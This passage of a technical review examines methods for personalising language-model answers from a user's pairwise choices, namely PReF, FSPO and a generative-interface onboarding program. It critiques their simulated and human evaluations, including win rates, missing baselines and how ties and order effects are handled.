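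PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table. If some users keep choosing the shorter answer and others the longer one, that division will probably be one of the patterns. PReF then trains a small language model (Qwen 2.5, half a billion parameters) to predict the pairs' scores from their text, so it can score answers that were never in the table. Finally, it adjusts this model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This last step is necessary because the SVD treats the ones and zeros as ordinary quantities, when they are the results of uncertain choices.

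Different sets of weights and base scores can fit the data equally well. Doubling every weight and halving every base score leaves the rewards unchanged, so either set of numbers can grow very large without worsening the fit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that large values hurt performance, so they added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation). Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the results varied more without the penalty, and much more without the SVD start, especially for new users.

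The penalty fixes the scale of the base functions but doesn't determine what each one means. The professional's reward, 3 × conciseness + 1 × formality, equals 2 × (conciseness + formality) + 1 × (conciseness − formality), so a program could equally well learn these two mixtures instead of the separate qualities. To interpret the base functions, the researchers calculated the main directions in which the answers' scores varied and asked GPT-4 to describe the answers at both ends of each direction. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to qualities the researchers had built into the simulated users.

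### Choosing what to ask a newcomer

Once the base functions are fixed, PReF fits a new person's Bradley-Terry weights to their choices by logistic regression, again with a penalty on large weights. This problem has a single best solution, unlike the problem of learning the base functions. A choice that goes against the person's taste shifts the estimate, but later choices can shift it back. PReF therefore tolerates such choices better than UserAlign, which permanently discards the weights that a choice contradicts.

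To pick the next comparison, the program asks how far its prediction for a pair could be wrong. It keeps a running record of the evidence, H, which starts at the strength of the penalty, β, in every direction. Each answered pair adds

p × (1 − p) × d dᵀ

to H, where d lists the differences between the two answers' base scores and p is the predicted chance of choosing the first. A close call, with p near 50%, adds the most. The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to

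√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

and the program shows the pair for which this is largest. That tends to be a pair with a strong contrast in some quality about which the person's choices have so far revealed little.

Suppose a new user has made one choice, picking the more concise of two answers that differ by 1 in conciseness and are equally formal. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the estimated weight on conciseness is 1.63 and the weight on formality is still zero. Under the model, that choice now has a probability of 84%, so it adds 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.14, to the evidence on conciseness, raising it from 0.1 to 0.24. The uncertainty is then 1/√0.24, or about 2.1, for another pair of the same kind, and 1/√0.1, or about 3.2, for a pair that differs by 1 only in formality, so the program next shows a pair that differs in formality.

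Unlike UserAlign, PReF tries to learn all the weights, because it doesn't know what the person will ask later.

In simulation, 15 comparisons chosen in this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers measured how well the estimated reward identified the answers that simulated users preferred, not how much anyone liked the resulting outputs. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists PReF among the methods whose developers assume that a better reward model leads to better outputs, and argues that this assumption will probably fail. Everyone in the human study received actively selected comparisons, so the reduction from more than 40 comparisons to 15 has not been tested with people.

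### How well the weights work in simulation

The simulated users come from a dataset called Attributes. It has seven qualities, each with two opposite traits: verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, engaging or unengaging, polite or rude, enthusiastic or demure, confident or uncertain. Each user has one trait from each of two qualities, which makes 84 combinations. GPT-4o played each user and was instructed to prefer responses with those traits, such as concise and formal ones.

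With GPT-4o again as the judge, PReF's answers beat non-personalised ones in 77% of comparisons after five choices from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Its win rate was more than 25 points above that of a pooled-preference model. However, the dataset puts a pooled model at a disadvantage, because for every user who wants concise answers, another wants verbose ones. The intended tastes cancel out on each quality, so the average user has hardly any preference to learn. On a second dataset, in which GPT-4o simulated people using their PRISM survey answers, the advantage was only about 10 points.

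Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, found that a pooled model can predict new users' choices better than PReF. They tested PReF on PersonalLLM, another set of simulated users. For users in the training data, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices and the pooled model 90.3%. For new users, PReF predicted 81.1% and the pooled model 90.5%. PReF's base functions were evidently good enough, so the problem was in estimating new users' weights. Lee and colleagues attribute it to PReF estimating each new user's weights without drawing on what other users tend to like, and treating the estimate as exact however few choices support it.

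The penalty may explain some of the loss. It pulls a newcomer's weights towards zero, which represents a person with no preferences. The average person would be a more sensible first guess. In Attributes, the average person is nearly the same as a person with no preferences. But in a population where people agree about most things, PReF has to relearn their shared preferences from each newcomer's few choices. However, Lee and colleagues were testing PReF as a rival to their own method, and they gave it a fixed set of each user's choices, so it couldn't pick its own comparisons.

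Their rival method represents a user's taste as a range of possibilities and compares it with patterns shared across users. It predicted 95.1% of new users' choices on the same data. On PRISM, the gain was much smaller, with 61.8% of choices predicted, against 60.1% for the pooled model.

### The study with 28 volunteers

For the human study, Shenfeld and colleagues kept the base functions they had learned from the 84 simulated users and estimated only the weights for real people. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer read instructions in a web app, then saw 30 different questions, each with two answers. Volunteers could choose either answer or neither.

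For the first 15 questions, used for training, PReF selected both the question and the pair of answers based on the participant's earlier choices. For the last 15, used for evaluation, the app drew questions at random and showed a baseline response from GPT-4o alongside a version of it personalised with the participant's weights. The researchers did not tell participants about the change from training to evaluation.

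This arrangement avoids two problems with UserAlign's test, which repeated the training question and announced the evaluation in a heading. PReF's participants had no earlier choice to stand by, and no reason to start acting consistently or helpfully at question 16. The study tested the same people on new questions with new answers, which is close to what an assistant would face if it learned someone's taste one day and used it the next. Because the questions in the second half were random, the program also couldn't choose to be tested on those where its estimate was most secure.

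The researchers don't report whether the personalised answer appeared equally often on each side of the screen, which matters if people tend to favour one side. The abstract refers to personalisation from ten responses, but that figure comes from simulation. The human participants all made 15 training comparisons and the researchers tested only the final estimate, so we can't tell from the study how quickly the benefit arrived.

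### Some loved it and some were indifferent

Participants preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's in 67% of evaluation comparisons, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is wide for 420 comparisons, probably because results varied so much between participants. All of it is above 50%, so the personalised answers most likely had an advantage.

A choice of "neither" counted as a tie, but the paper doesn't say how ties counted towards the win rate, which can change the result. If someone preferred the personalised answer nine times and the baseline three times, and chose neither three times, the win rate would be 70% with ties counted as half-wins, 75% with ties excluded and 60% with ties counted as losses.

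A histogram of individual win rates shows that some participants preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while another group was close to indifferent. Luck can't easily explain this spread. Someone with a true win rate of 67% would prefer the personalised answer in at least 14 of 15 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so the expected number among 28 such people is less than one.

The text accompanying the histogram gives the number of participants as 25, not 28, without explanation. If the 67% is the average for those 25, and the other three were indifferent, the average for all 28 would be 65%. This is unlikely to change the conclusion, but with so few participants the authors should have accounted for everyone.

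Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions covered too few qualities, so PReF had no way to improve on the baseline for some people. That is plausible, but the indifferent participants may also have had weak preferences about style, or strong ones that 15 choices estimated poorly. The researchers didn't report the estimated weights, which could help to distinguish these explanations. Small weights would suggest weak or undetected tastes, while large weights with a 50% win rate would suggest a wrong estimate.

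The participants who almost always preferred the personalised answer may have liked the way the study produced such answers, regardless of whom they were tailored to.

### Personalised or just revised?

The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they personalised its answers by selecting from several revisions. GPT-4o wrote the baseline, then revised it many times, each time following an instruction to show two randomly chosen traits, such as concise and humorous. PReF then scored the revisions with the participant's weights and picked the best. The baseline and revision prompts both asked for a single paragraph that wasn't too long.

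Shenfeld and colleagues always started from the baseline to control for other differences, and this does keep the two answers similar in content. But it also makes the personalised answer a revision of the baseline, and a revision may be clearer or livelier for everybody. As with UserAlign, the program could also pick out whatever in the pool nearly all readers like. For example, hardly anyone wants a rude answer from an assistant, so a program that learns "this person prefers politeness" has learned something that is true of nearly everyone else too.

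*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) shows how high a win rate can be without any knowledge of the judge. The researchers studied an assistant that offers help unprompted, and they personalised its responses to invented people. They then showed these responses to 34 real participants, next to responses from a non-personalised baseline. Each participant judged ten pairs, and they chose the personalised response 62% of the time, although none of the responses had been tailored to them. That is uncomfortably close to PReF's 67%, but the tasks are quite different, so the 62% is not an estimate of what revision alone would have achieved in PReF.

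A better control would use another participant's weights. For each evaluation question, the program would pick one revision with Anna's weights and one with Ben's, from the same pool, and Anna would compare each with the baseline. The selection process would be the same for both revisions except for whose weights were used. If Anna's revision beat the baseline 67% of the time and Ben's beat it 50% of the time, the whole gain would come from fitting the person. If Ben's won 62% of the time instead, 12 of the 17 points above an even split would be a general improvement and only five would be personal. Showing Anna both revisions side by side would test the difference more directly. The researchers could have used some of the 15 evaluation comparisons for this without recruiting anyone else.

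Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, ran something close to this control, although they built their profiles from questionnaires and an interview instead of pairwise choices. They asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign with help from GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 116 to a generic assistant, 114 to one that had their own profile, and 101 to one that had another participant's profile. About 90% of people in each profile group said the assistant seemed tailored to them, compared with 72% in the generic group. People evidently can't tell whether an assistant has the right profile, at least not when asked a yes-or-no question at the end.

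A language model graded the quality of the campaigns from 1 to 10. In an analysis that accounted for marketing skills, a person's own profile raised the grade by 2.4 points over the generic assistant, and a stranger's profile raised it by 1.4, each with a standard error of 1.1. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that a person's own profile worked better than a stranger's.

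The result of the control also depends on who the other person is. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-9B records of what a user had written or rated before, and measured how much more probable this made the user's actual next response. The user's own records raised the measure by 0.041, closely matched records from other people by 0.024, and another person's whole profile by only 0.005. Most of the benefit therefore looks generic if the other person is a close match, but personal if the match is poor. Giving the model another person's whole profile instead of the user's own records lowered the score for the quality of the finished task by only 2%. It would make sense for a study like PReF's to pair each participant with several others at random and report how the result changes with the distance between their weights.

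*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reports a cross-check of this kind with simulated users. In each of six pairs of personas, both personas judged outputs from both personalised models, and each favoured its own model. Real personalisation should produce this result, although simulated users with deliberately different tastes are the easiest case.

Another option is to keep the procedure but replace the participant's weights with standard ones. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the outputs were suggestions for what a rejected credit applicant could change to get approval. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's comparisons. In a later session, people chose suggestions based on their own weights over suggestions based on non-personalised weights 80.2% of the time. This design rules out any effect of an extra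 draft. But the non-personalised weights treated all features alike, and weights averaged over participants might have been harder to beat.

For a company deciding whether to personalise at all, the more relevant comparison is with averaged weights. If the revision that suits the average participant did as well as the individual ones, the company could give it to everyone without asking them any questions. A comparison with another person's weights would better test whether PReF learned anything about the individual. The human study included neither comparison, so the 67% shows that people preferred the final version to GPT-4o's first draft, but only suggests that it suited them personally.

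### Whose tastes, and which ones

The volunteers, young researchers in technical fields at two neighbouring universities, probably agree about style more than the public does, and many of them may dislike padding or exaggerated enthusiasm. If so, a single revised style could please most of them and raise the win rate without any personalisation. The study can't show whether personal weights would help more among people with more varied tastes, or help less because the base functions fit those people badly.

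The base functions were learned from the choices of simulated users, all of them GPT-4o following a one-line instruction. A real reader may care whether an answer gives examples, admits what is uncertain or gets to the point before explaining it. None of these was among the seven qualities, so even a perfect set of weights might miss them. Because a neural network computes the base functions, PReF could in principle represent a preference for medium length, which a plain weight on length can't. But the simulated users wanted either verbose or concise answers, so their choices gave the network no examples of people who want something in between.

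*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares human and synthetic data at each stage of personalisation and finds that human data exposes weaknesses at every one. Even the scores of reward models trained to judge personalised answers correlated only modestly with people's own ratings. Given these weaknesses, it is encouraging if PReF's base functions from simulated users helped real users at all. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly call their 67% notable given such simple features.

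The researchers also explain why they didn't learn the base functions from people. Factorising the table requires several users to judge the same pair, and most public datasets don't have such overlaps. In PRISM, for example, each person had their own conversations, so the researchers had to use GPT-4o to guess the missing judgments. A human version of the Attributes table would need 84 people to each make the same 100 comparisons.

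## FSPO: using a person's choices as examples in the prompt

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a person's choices into the prompt as examples, whereas PReF reduces the person's taste to a handful of weights. The method then adds the new question and has a language model write an answer for that person, changing only the prompt from one person to the next.

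Any chatbot can try to learn from a person's choices in the prompt, but the small model in the paper, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, needs training to do it well. Before FSPO training, its answers with a simulated user's choices in the prompt beat its ordinary answers in 63.2% of comparisons. After training, the figure was 82.6%.

### One training step

The training data come from many simulated users. Each has a written description, and a language model chose between pairs of answers on that user's behalf. At each training step, the program picks a user and copies a few of their comparisons into the prompt, with the preferred answers marked. It then takes a different comparison by the same user and adjusts the model being trained to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

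In the paper's example, the user is a family-oriented 30-year-old man from California. One comparison in the prompt shows that he would rather take his children to a museum at the weekend than go on a bar crawl. The held-out question is about planning a five-day trip to Mexico, and he prefers an answer about family-friendly fun on the Riviera Maya to one about the nightlife in Cancún.

The adjustment follows a rule called IPO. With p for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and p₀ for the probability under a fixed reference model:

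h = log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β sets the target for h. The paper's recommended β of 0.005 makes the target 100. If training has added 30 to the log-probability of the Riviera Maya answer and subtracted 20 from that of the Cancún answer, h is 50, and the next adjustment pushes the two further apart. If h were above 100, the adjustment would pull them closer together. These totals add up over every word of an answer, so the change per word is small. Replacing IPO with DPO, a similar rule based on the Bradley-Terry model, gave almost the same win rate, 81.3%.

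Another simulated user might prefer Cancún. A pooled-preference model would receive both choices without any information about who made them, so it could only favour the more common one. In FSPO, each user's prompt contains that user's earlier choices, so the model can fit both users by learning how earlier choices predict later ones. Researchers call this meta-learning because the model learns how to learn a new user's taste.

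A real person's training comparisons go into the prompt just as the simulated ones did, with no further fitting. The drawbacks are that FSPO provides no weights to inspect and has no procedure for choosing which comparison to ask next.

### Describing the user first

In an optional step called user description rationalisation (RAT), the model turns the examples into a paragraph about the user. It then answers the question with both the examples and the paragraph in the prompt. To train this step, the researchers sample descriptions from the model and reward the ones closer in meaning to the user's true description. With this step, the win rate rose from 82.6% to 90.3%, almost level with the 90.9% that the original Llama model achieved with the true description in its prompt.

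Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the step effectively recovers the true description, but in their own example the two descriptions match only loosely. The true one is of a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a travel blog, is interested in van life, likes dark humour and wants long-term financial security. The generated one is of a thoughtful nature lover who puts human connection above technology and material wealth. It doesn't identify her as a keen traveller, and it would fit many people. A simpler explanation for the near-tie may be that the model with the generated description had been through FSPO's training and the model with the true description had not.

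A description of someone can't contain more information about them than the choices it is based on, but it may help a small model use that information, and it can save space in the prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *POPI* that methods like FSPO fill the prompt with raw examples and are sensitive to noise in them. They train a separate model to summarise the user, and reward summaries that help to distinguish the answers the user preferred from those they rejected. This is more practical than RAT's reward, which needs a true description to compare against, because only simulated users come with one.

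### How many users the choices can tell apart

N choices between two options have at most 2^N possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. That limit is 256 for eight choices and 512 for nine. If two people answer the same nine comparisons identically, FSPO receives the same prompt for both and cannot distinguish them, even if they disagree about other things.

The true number is usually well below this ceiling, because a choice carries a full bit only if people split evenly on it. If nine in ten people pick the same option in each pair, each choice carries 0.47 bits, and nine independent choices distinguish people about as well as 19 equally common patterns would.

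Singh and colleagues think that such a narrow record of the user may help a model trained on simulated users work for real ones. This makes sense, because a real person's chat history could look quite unlike a simulated one, whereas a list of nine choices has the same form whoever made it. But real users' choices may still be correlated with one another differently from simulated users' choices. In another of the paper's examples, someone prefers a quiet birthday dinner to a rooftop party. FSPO infers introversion from this and suggests photography as a hobby. That helps only if real people who like quiet birthdays also tend to like quiet hobbies.

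### Varied answers, consistent users

The model in the human study was trained on the Roleplay dataset. The researchers created 1,500 simulated users for this dataset by writing 30 descriptions for each combination of age, gender and location. GPT-4o wrote both questions that anyone might ask and questions suited to a particular group, such as questions about retirement for older people.

The researchers wanted the answers to vary because a choice between two similar answers reveals little about the user. Sampling repeatedly from one model didn't give enough variety, so they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write a separate answer from each one. For a question about a weekend in San Francisco, the viewpoints included museums, a hike and a ten-course dinner. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.94 with ordinary sampling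 to 0.78 with viewpoints, and to 0.71 when several models wrote the answers.

The users' choices also had to be consistent with each other. If a user's description doesn't mention diet, a language model playing that user may pick a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Earlier choices then don't predict later ones, so training doesn't teach the model to use its examples.

To fix this, the researchers gave GPT-4o a description and a pair of answers. If the description didn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to justify the pick. One user began as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. After a question about careers in digital marketing, GPT-4o added that she prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities. The researchers then used the finished descriptions to label all the comparisons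 again and discarded any label that changed when the two answers swapped places.

The refinement cut the average entropy of a choice, a measure of its unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to a change from a 66–34 split between the two answers to a 97–3 split. At 97–3, a user would repeat a choice 94% of the time, while the real people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68% of the time. FSPO may therefore have learned to infer more from each choice than real people's choices justify.

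The researchers also checked how often users disagreed with each other, and regenerated data if they disagreed too much. Some overlap in preferences helps the model apply what it learned from one user to another. It also lets a pooled model learn shared preferences, unlike in PReF's Attributes dataset, where the simulated users' tastes largely cancelled out.

### Nine choices, then eleven tests

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, balanced by gender and continent, on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The instructions in the paper's appendix describe a personalisation study with 20 questions, nine on the first page and 11 on the second. Each question came with two answers, and participants picked the one they preferred.

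The nine choices on the first page were the training comparisons. On the second page, participants compared a personalised answer with a baseline response for each of 11 held-out questions. The researchers randomised the order of both questions and answers. As in the PReF study, the test questions were new to participants, so they could not raise FSPO's score by repeating an earlier choice.

The researchers fixed the pairs on the first page to keep costs down, which let them generate an answer for every possible pattern of choices in advance. If all nine choices went into the prompt, there were 512 patterns and 5,632 personalised answers for the 11 questions. Because the pairs were fixed, nobody received comparisons chosen to resolve what their earlier choices had left unclear.

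FSPO may have received information beyond participants' choices, because the researchers used age group, continent and gender to choose the questions. If someone's first page included a question about retirement, its presence in the prompt would be a clue to their age, whichever answer they picked. The baseline model never saw those first-page questions.

For the second page, the researchers told the base model to write about 250 words, the average for FSPO, and to use paragraphs instead of lists. They also made sure that its answer and FSPO's presented the same number of viewpoints, because many people seem to prefer a direct answer to a survey of options. These precautions are a sensible way to limit the effect of format, but an assistant that knows nothing about the user might do well to offer several options, and a baseline restricted to one has to guess. The answers were also long for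 a paid online task, with about 5,500 words on the second page alone, so some participants probably skimmed.

Participants preferred FSPO's answer to the base model's in 68.2% of comparisons, and to that of the same Llama model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in 72.3%. The paper gives margins of ±1.93 and ±1.34 points, respectively. The second looks too small for 50 people answering 11 questions. An earlier version, by Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), had 25 participants and reported 71.2% against the base model and the same 72.3% against SFT. The unchanged figure may be a coincidence, or the added participants may have compared FSPO only with the base model.

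### The missing pooled model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The SFT baseline learned from answers in FSPO's own dataset, many of them by larger models, so practice on this kind of question or imitating better answers can't explain why FSPO beat it. Unlike either baseline, though, FSPO had learned from that dataset's comparisons which of two answers the dataset's users tend to prefer. Either that training or the participant's own choices in FSPO's prompt could explain its success.

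In simulation, the researchers did include a model that separates the two. They trained a pooled-preference model, which the project page for *FSPO* calls "aggregated IPO", by applying IPO to all the simulated users' choices together, with no examples in the prompt. It beat the base model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. The pooled model had no information about the individual, yet it exceeded an even split by 22.4 points, about two thirds of FSPO's 32.6.

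The user's examples helped much less without IPO. FSPO first trains a model to imitate the preferred answers, with the user's examples in its prompt, and then applies IPO. After only the first step, the Llama model's win rate was 62.8%, ten points below the pooled model. FSPO did no better than the pooled model when it had four or fewer examples. Its win rate was 65.7% with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

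All these win rates are probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. Those are mostly close calls, so dropping them pushes a win rate away from 50%. For example, if 20 of 100 verdicts changed and FSPO won 66 of the other 80, its win rate would be 82.5%, but counting the 20 as ties would make it 76%. The pooled model's win rate has the same problem, so the ranking of the two should hold.

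The human study left out the pooled model, so its 68.2% win rate could come largely from answers that most people would prefer to the base model's. As a rough estimate under the Bradley-Terry model, the simulated win rates imply that FSPO would beat the pooled model about 64% of the time. If general and personal improvement contributed to the human result in the same proportions as in the simulations, real participants would prefer FSPO to the pooled model only about 57% of the time. That would still be a useful gain, but much smaller than the published result suggests.

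Some evidence from real people suggests that FSPO does more than this. Singh and colleagues also trained it on PRISM, the public dataset of people's ratings, where it predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for the pooled model. This gap is surprisingly large, since on the same dataset Lee and colleagues' method beat their pooled model by less than two points, and Chen found that personal information added almost nothing. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same opening message, so an answer in a test pair could also have appeared among the examples. If the examples show that someone prefers A to B and B to C, a model can predict A over C without learning anything about that person's general taste. Singh and colleagues don't describe how they separated the examples from the test pairs, so this result is weak evidence for individual adaptation.

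*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to expect a smaller gap with real people. It predicts which research proposals an individual scientist will prefer, starting from the preferences of scientists in general. For real researchers, these general preferences already predicted well. Adjusting the weight of each criterion to the individual didn't improve the overall result, and adding personal rules for particular contexts helped modestly. Adjusting the weights was enough for one group of simulated users, but those users' preferences were built from trade-offs between the same criteria.

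Including the pooled model in the human study would have taken little extra work. The researchers had already trained it, and because it gives everyone the same answer, it would have needed only 11 new answers, although participants would have had more to read. (The later PRISM-X study did include a pooled baseline in its human test.) For each participant, the researchers also had the answer meant for someone who had made the opposite nine choices. Showing participants that answer would have added a control based on another person's preferences, which the PReF study lacked.

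## Generated interfaces: eight questions for a new user, informed by twenty earlier ones

PReF used simulated users because it lacked a dataset in which several real people judged the same pairs. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* provides one, but its pairs are pictures of app screens instead of written answers. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs, giving 12,000 labels. The researchers then used these labels to help estimate a new user's taste from eight comparisons, a process they call onboarding.

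The screens are generative user interfaces, which a language model codes on request. Nobody can write a settings menu for a screen that doesn't exist yet, and many people can't say what they like until they see it, so asking them to choose between finished screens is a natural way to learn their preferences.

### The same 600 pairs for everyone

The study used 100 written descriptions of mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of each screen, which made six pairs per description. For each pair, participants chose one of four answers, with no neutral option: A much better, A better, B better or B much better.

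Judging 600 pairs is tiring, so participants could stop a timer and return in a later session. They spent between two and a half and four hours on the task, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair, and earned $15.55 an hour. All 12,000 labels therefore cost roughly $780 to $1,240 in participant pay, so the usual reliance on simulated users seems less necessary.

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) appears to have published the same labels earlier, since its counts and agreement figures are identical. It describes the participants as professional designers who spent about 90 minutes, while the later paper describes a mix of students with some design training and people with design-related jobs. The difference matters because disagreement among professionals would be more surprising.

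Participants used the scale very differently. One chose a "much better" option for 0.17% of pairs (one in 600) and another for 94%, so the same answer can mean different things from different people. Preference strength still seems to carry information within one person's answers. When Peng and colleagues trained models on a single participant's labels, the models correctly predicted 60.2% of that participant's other choices with strength included and 57.2% without it.

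### What identical pairs make measurable

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that because PRISM lacks shared items, it is impossible to measure how often people disagree about the same item. If one participant favours short answers and another favours long ones, they may have different tastes, or they may just have asked different questions.

In some datasets, annotators overlap only partly. Jha analysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, and found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. A couple of opinions per item are enough to estimate the average rate of disagreement, but not to identify which people have similar tastes. With 600 comparisons shared by 20 participants,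 researchers can estimate how often each of the 190 possible pairs of participants agrees, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

On average, two participants picked the same winner 62.4% of the time. People tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, rescales the figure so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

kappa = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

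Agreement would be about this high if every pair of screens split people three to one, but the actual splits varied a lot. Participants split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of the 600 pairs, including one that showed an upgrade screen in light and dark versions. Two people agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time about login screens, media players and a few other types.

### Different tastes or inconsistent answers?

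Two people can disagree about a pair because their tastes differ or because one of them might have answered differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices between texts only 68% of the time after three days. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would also agree with each other 68% of the time, which isn't far above 62.4%. The tasks are too different to subtract one number from the other, but the comparison shows why low agreement alone doesn't prove that people's tastes differ.

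The interface study had no blind repeat that could settle this. In a follow-up, 13 of the participants returned to the 106 most contested pairs and kept 92.7% of their choices, but the program showed them what they had chosen before.

The reasons participants wrote for those choices are better evidence. The researchers scored each participant's reasons on four contrasts, such as whether they talked more about readability or about visual polish. They repeatedly split the screen descriptions in half and checked whether participants scored similarly in both halves. The correlation was 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. It was lower for the use of images (0.68) and for light against dark colours (0.53, typically from only seven participants). People seem to return to the same concerns, although someone could also have a favourite way of justifying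 choices made for other reasons.

Peng and colleagues' models also support this conclusion. A model trained on one participant's 360 labels predicted that person's other choices better than a model trained on all 7,200 labels from the 20 participants (60.2% versus 57.5%). Random inconsistency can't produce such an advantage, because it contains no pattern for a model to learn. But the advantage is small, and 360 labels are far more than most users would provide.

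### Describing a newcomer by resemblance

PReF describes a new user by weights on shared qualities. The interface program instead describes a new user as a mixture of earlier users, for example 40% like one participant, 25% like another and a little like the rest, so it needs no list of qualities such as colour or density.

The 20 earlier users start with equal weights of 5%. After each of the newcomer's answers, the program multiplies every earlier user's weight by the probability that they would have given the same answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. This shifts weight toward earlier users who would probably have agreed with the newcomer. One surprising answer needn't rule anybody out, whereas in UserAlign it can.

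The newcomer will later see screens that no earlier user has judged. To predict a choice between two of these, the program turns each screenshot into a list of numbers with UIClip, a model trained to assess interface designs. It finds the 100 most similar pairs among the 360 in its training data and combines their labels, which run from −2 to 2:

score = sum over similar pairs of [similarity weight × sum over earlier users of (user weight × label)]

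The sign of the score gives the predicted winner. A "much better" counts twice as much as a "better", so the participant who used the strong options for 94% of pairs has nearly twice the influence of the one who almost never did. That difference reflects how people use the scale more than what they like.

### Expected information gain

The program chooses each of the eight comparisons by expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce its uncertainty about whom the newcomer resembles. It measures that uncertainty by entropy. With π for the user weights:

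H = −sum of π × log₂ π

Entropy is zero if one earlier user has all the weight, and highest if the weights are equal. For each possible question, the program works out what the weights would become after each possible answer, and averages the resulting entropies according to how likely each answer is:

expected information gain = H now − average H after the answer

Suppose there are only two types of user, equally likely at first. One type likes sparse screens and the other likes dense ones. The program can ask one of two questions. Question 1 shows a very sparse screen (A) and a very dense one (B). In question 2, the two screens differ only slightly in density.

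| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sparse type picks A | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the dense type picks A | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of A | 50% | 50% |
| Weights (sparse, dense) if the answer is A | 90%, 10% | 60%, 40% |
| Entropy before the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.469 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |

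If the answer is B, the weights swap and the entropy is the same. The program can't predict the answer to either question, yet the expected information gain from question 1 is about 18 times as large. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) show why in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The gain equals the overall uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the type were known. The best question is therefore one that each type would answer confidently but differently from the others. In question 2, most of the uncertainty comes from people of the same type answering unpredictably, so the answer reveals little about their type.

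Identifying one of 20 equally likely people takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits of information. Eight two-way answers as reliable as those to question 1 could provide at most 4.2 bits, and real participants are rarely that predictable. The four-point scale can add some information, but the program will normally end with a blend of earlier users rather than a single match.

Information about the newcomer is useful only if it changes which screen the program picks. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) criticizes information gain more generally because often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation. For example, if a newcomer mostly needs forms, learning which earlier users they resemble on media players may not help. The alternative is to calculate how much each answer would improve the final choice, but this usually takes more computation.

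### Leaving one person out

The researchers tested predictions for new users with leave-one-user-out testing, treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the newcomer and only the other 19 as earlier users. The program asked the newcomer up to eight questions from the training pairs, then predicted their choices on 120 other pairs. The researchers put all pairs containing the same screen in either the training set or the test set, so both the person and the screens were held out.

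In an earlier version of the paper, the program predicted 61.0% of choices before the new user had answered anything and 62.0% after eight answers. UIClip on its own predicted 56.5%. GPT-5.2 predicted 59.1% without any of the new user's answers, and did worse when the prompt included them.

The eight answers therefore added one percentage point, or about one more correct prediction in 120. Accuracy improved for most, but not all, numbers of answers. The labels from earlier users seem to have helped more, since the program was already 4.5 points ahead of UIClip before the first question.

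The revised paper adds several methods for comparison. One of them, VBPR, is closer to PReF because it learns visual factors shared by the earlier users and fits a short list of numbers, called a factor vector, to the new user's answers. Others retrain a model on those answers, look up the most similar ones, or have GPT-5.2 use them to write a guide to the person's taste. The researchers report that their method was the most accurate at every number of answers tested, but they call the improvement from personalisation modest.

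Participants' choices matched the majority in 66.9% of cases where they chose "better" and 77.7% where they chose "much better", or about 70% overall. Always predicting the majority's choice, without using any information about the individual, would therefore beat the 62% accuracy. The main difficulty seems to be judging unfamiliar screens, more than telling people apart.

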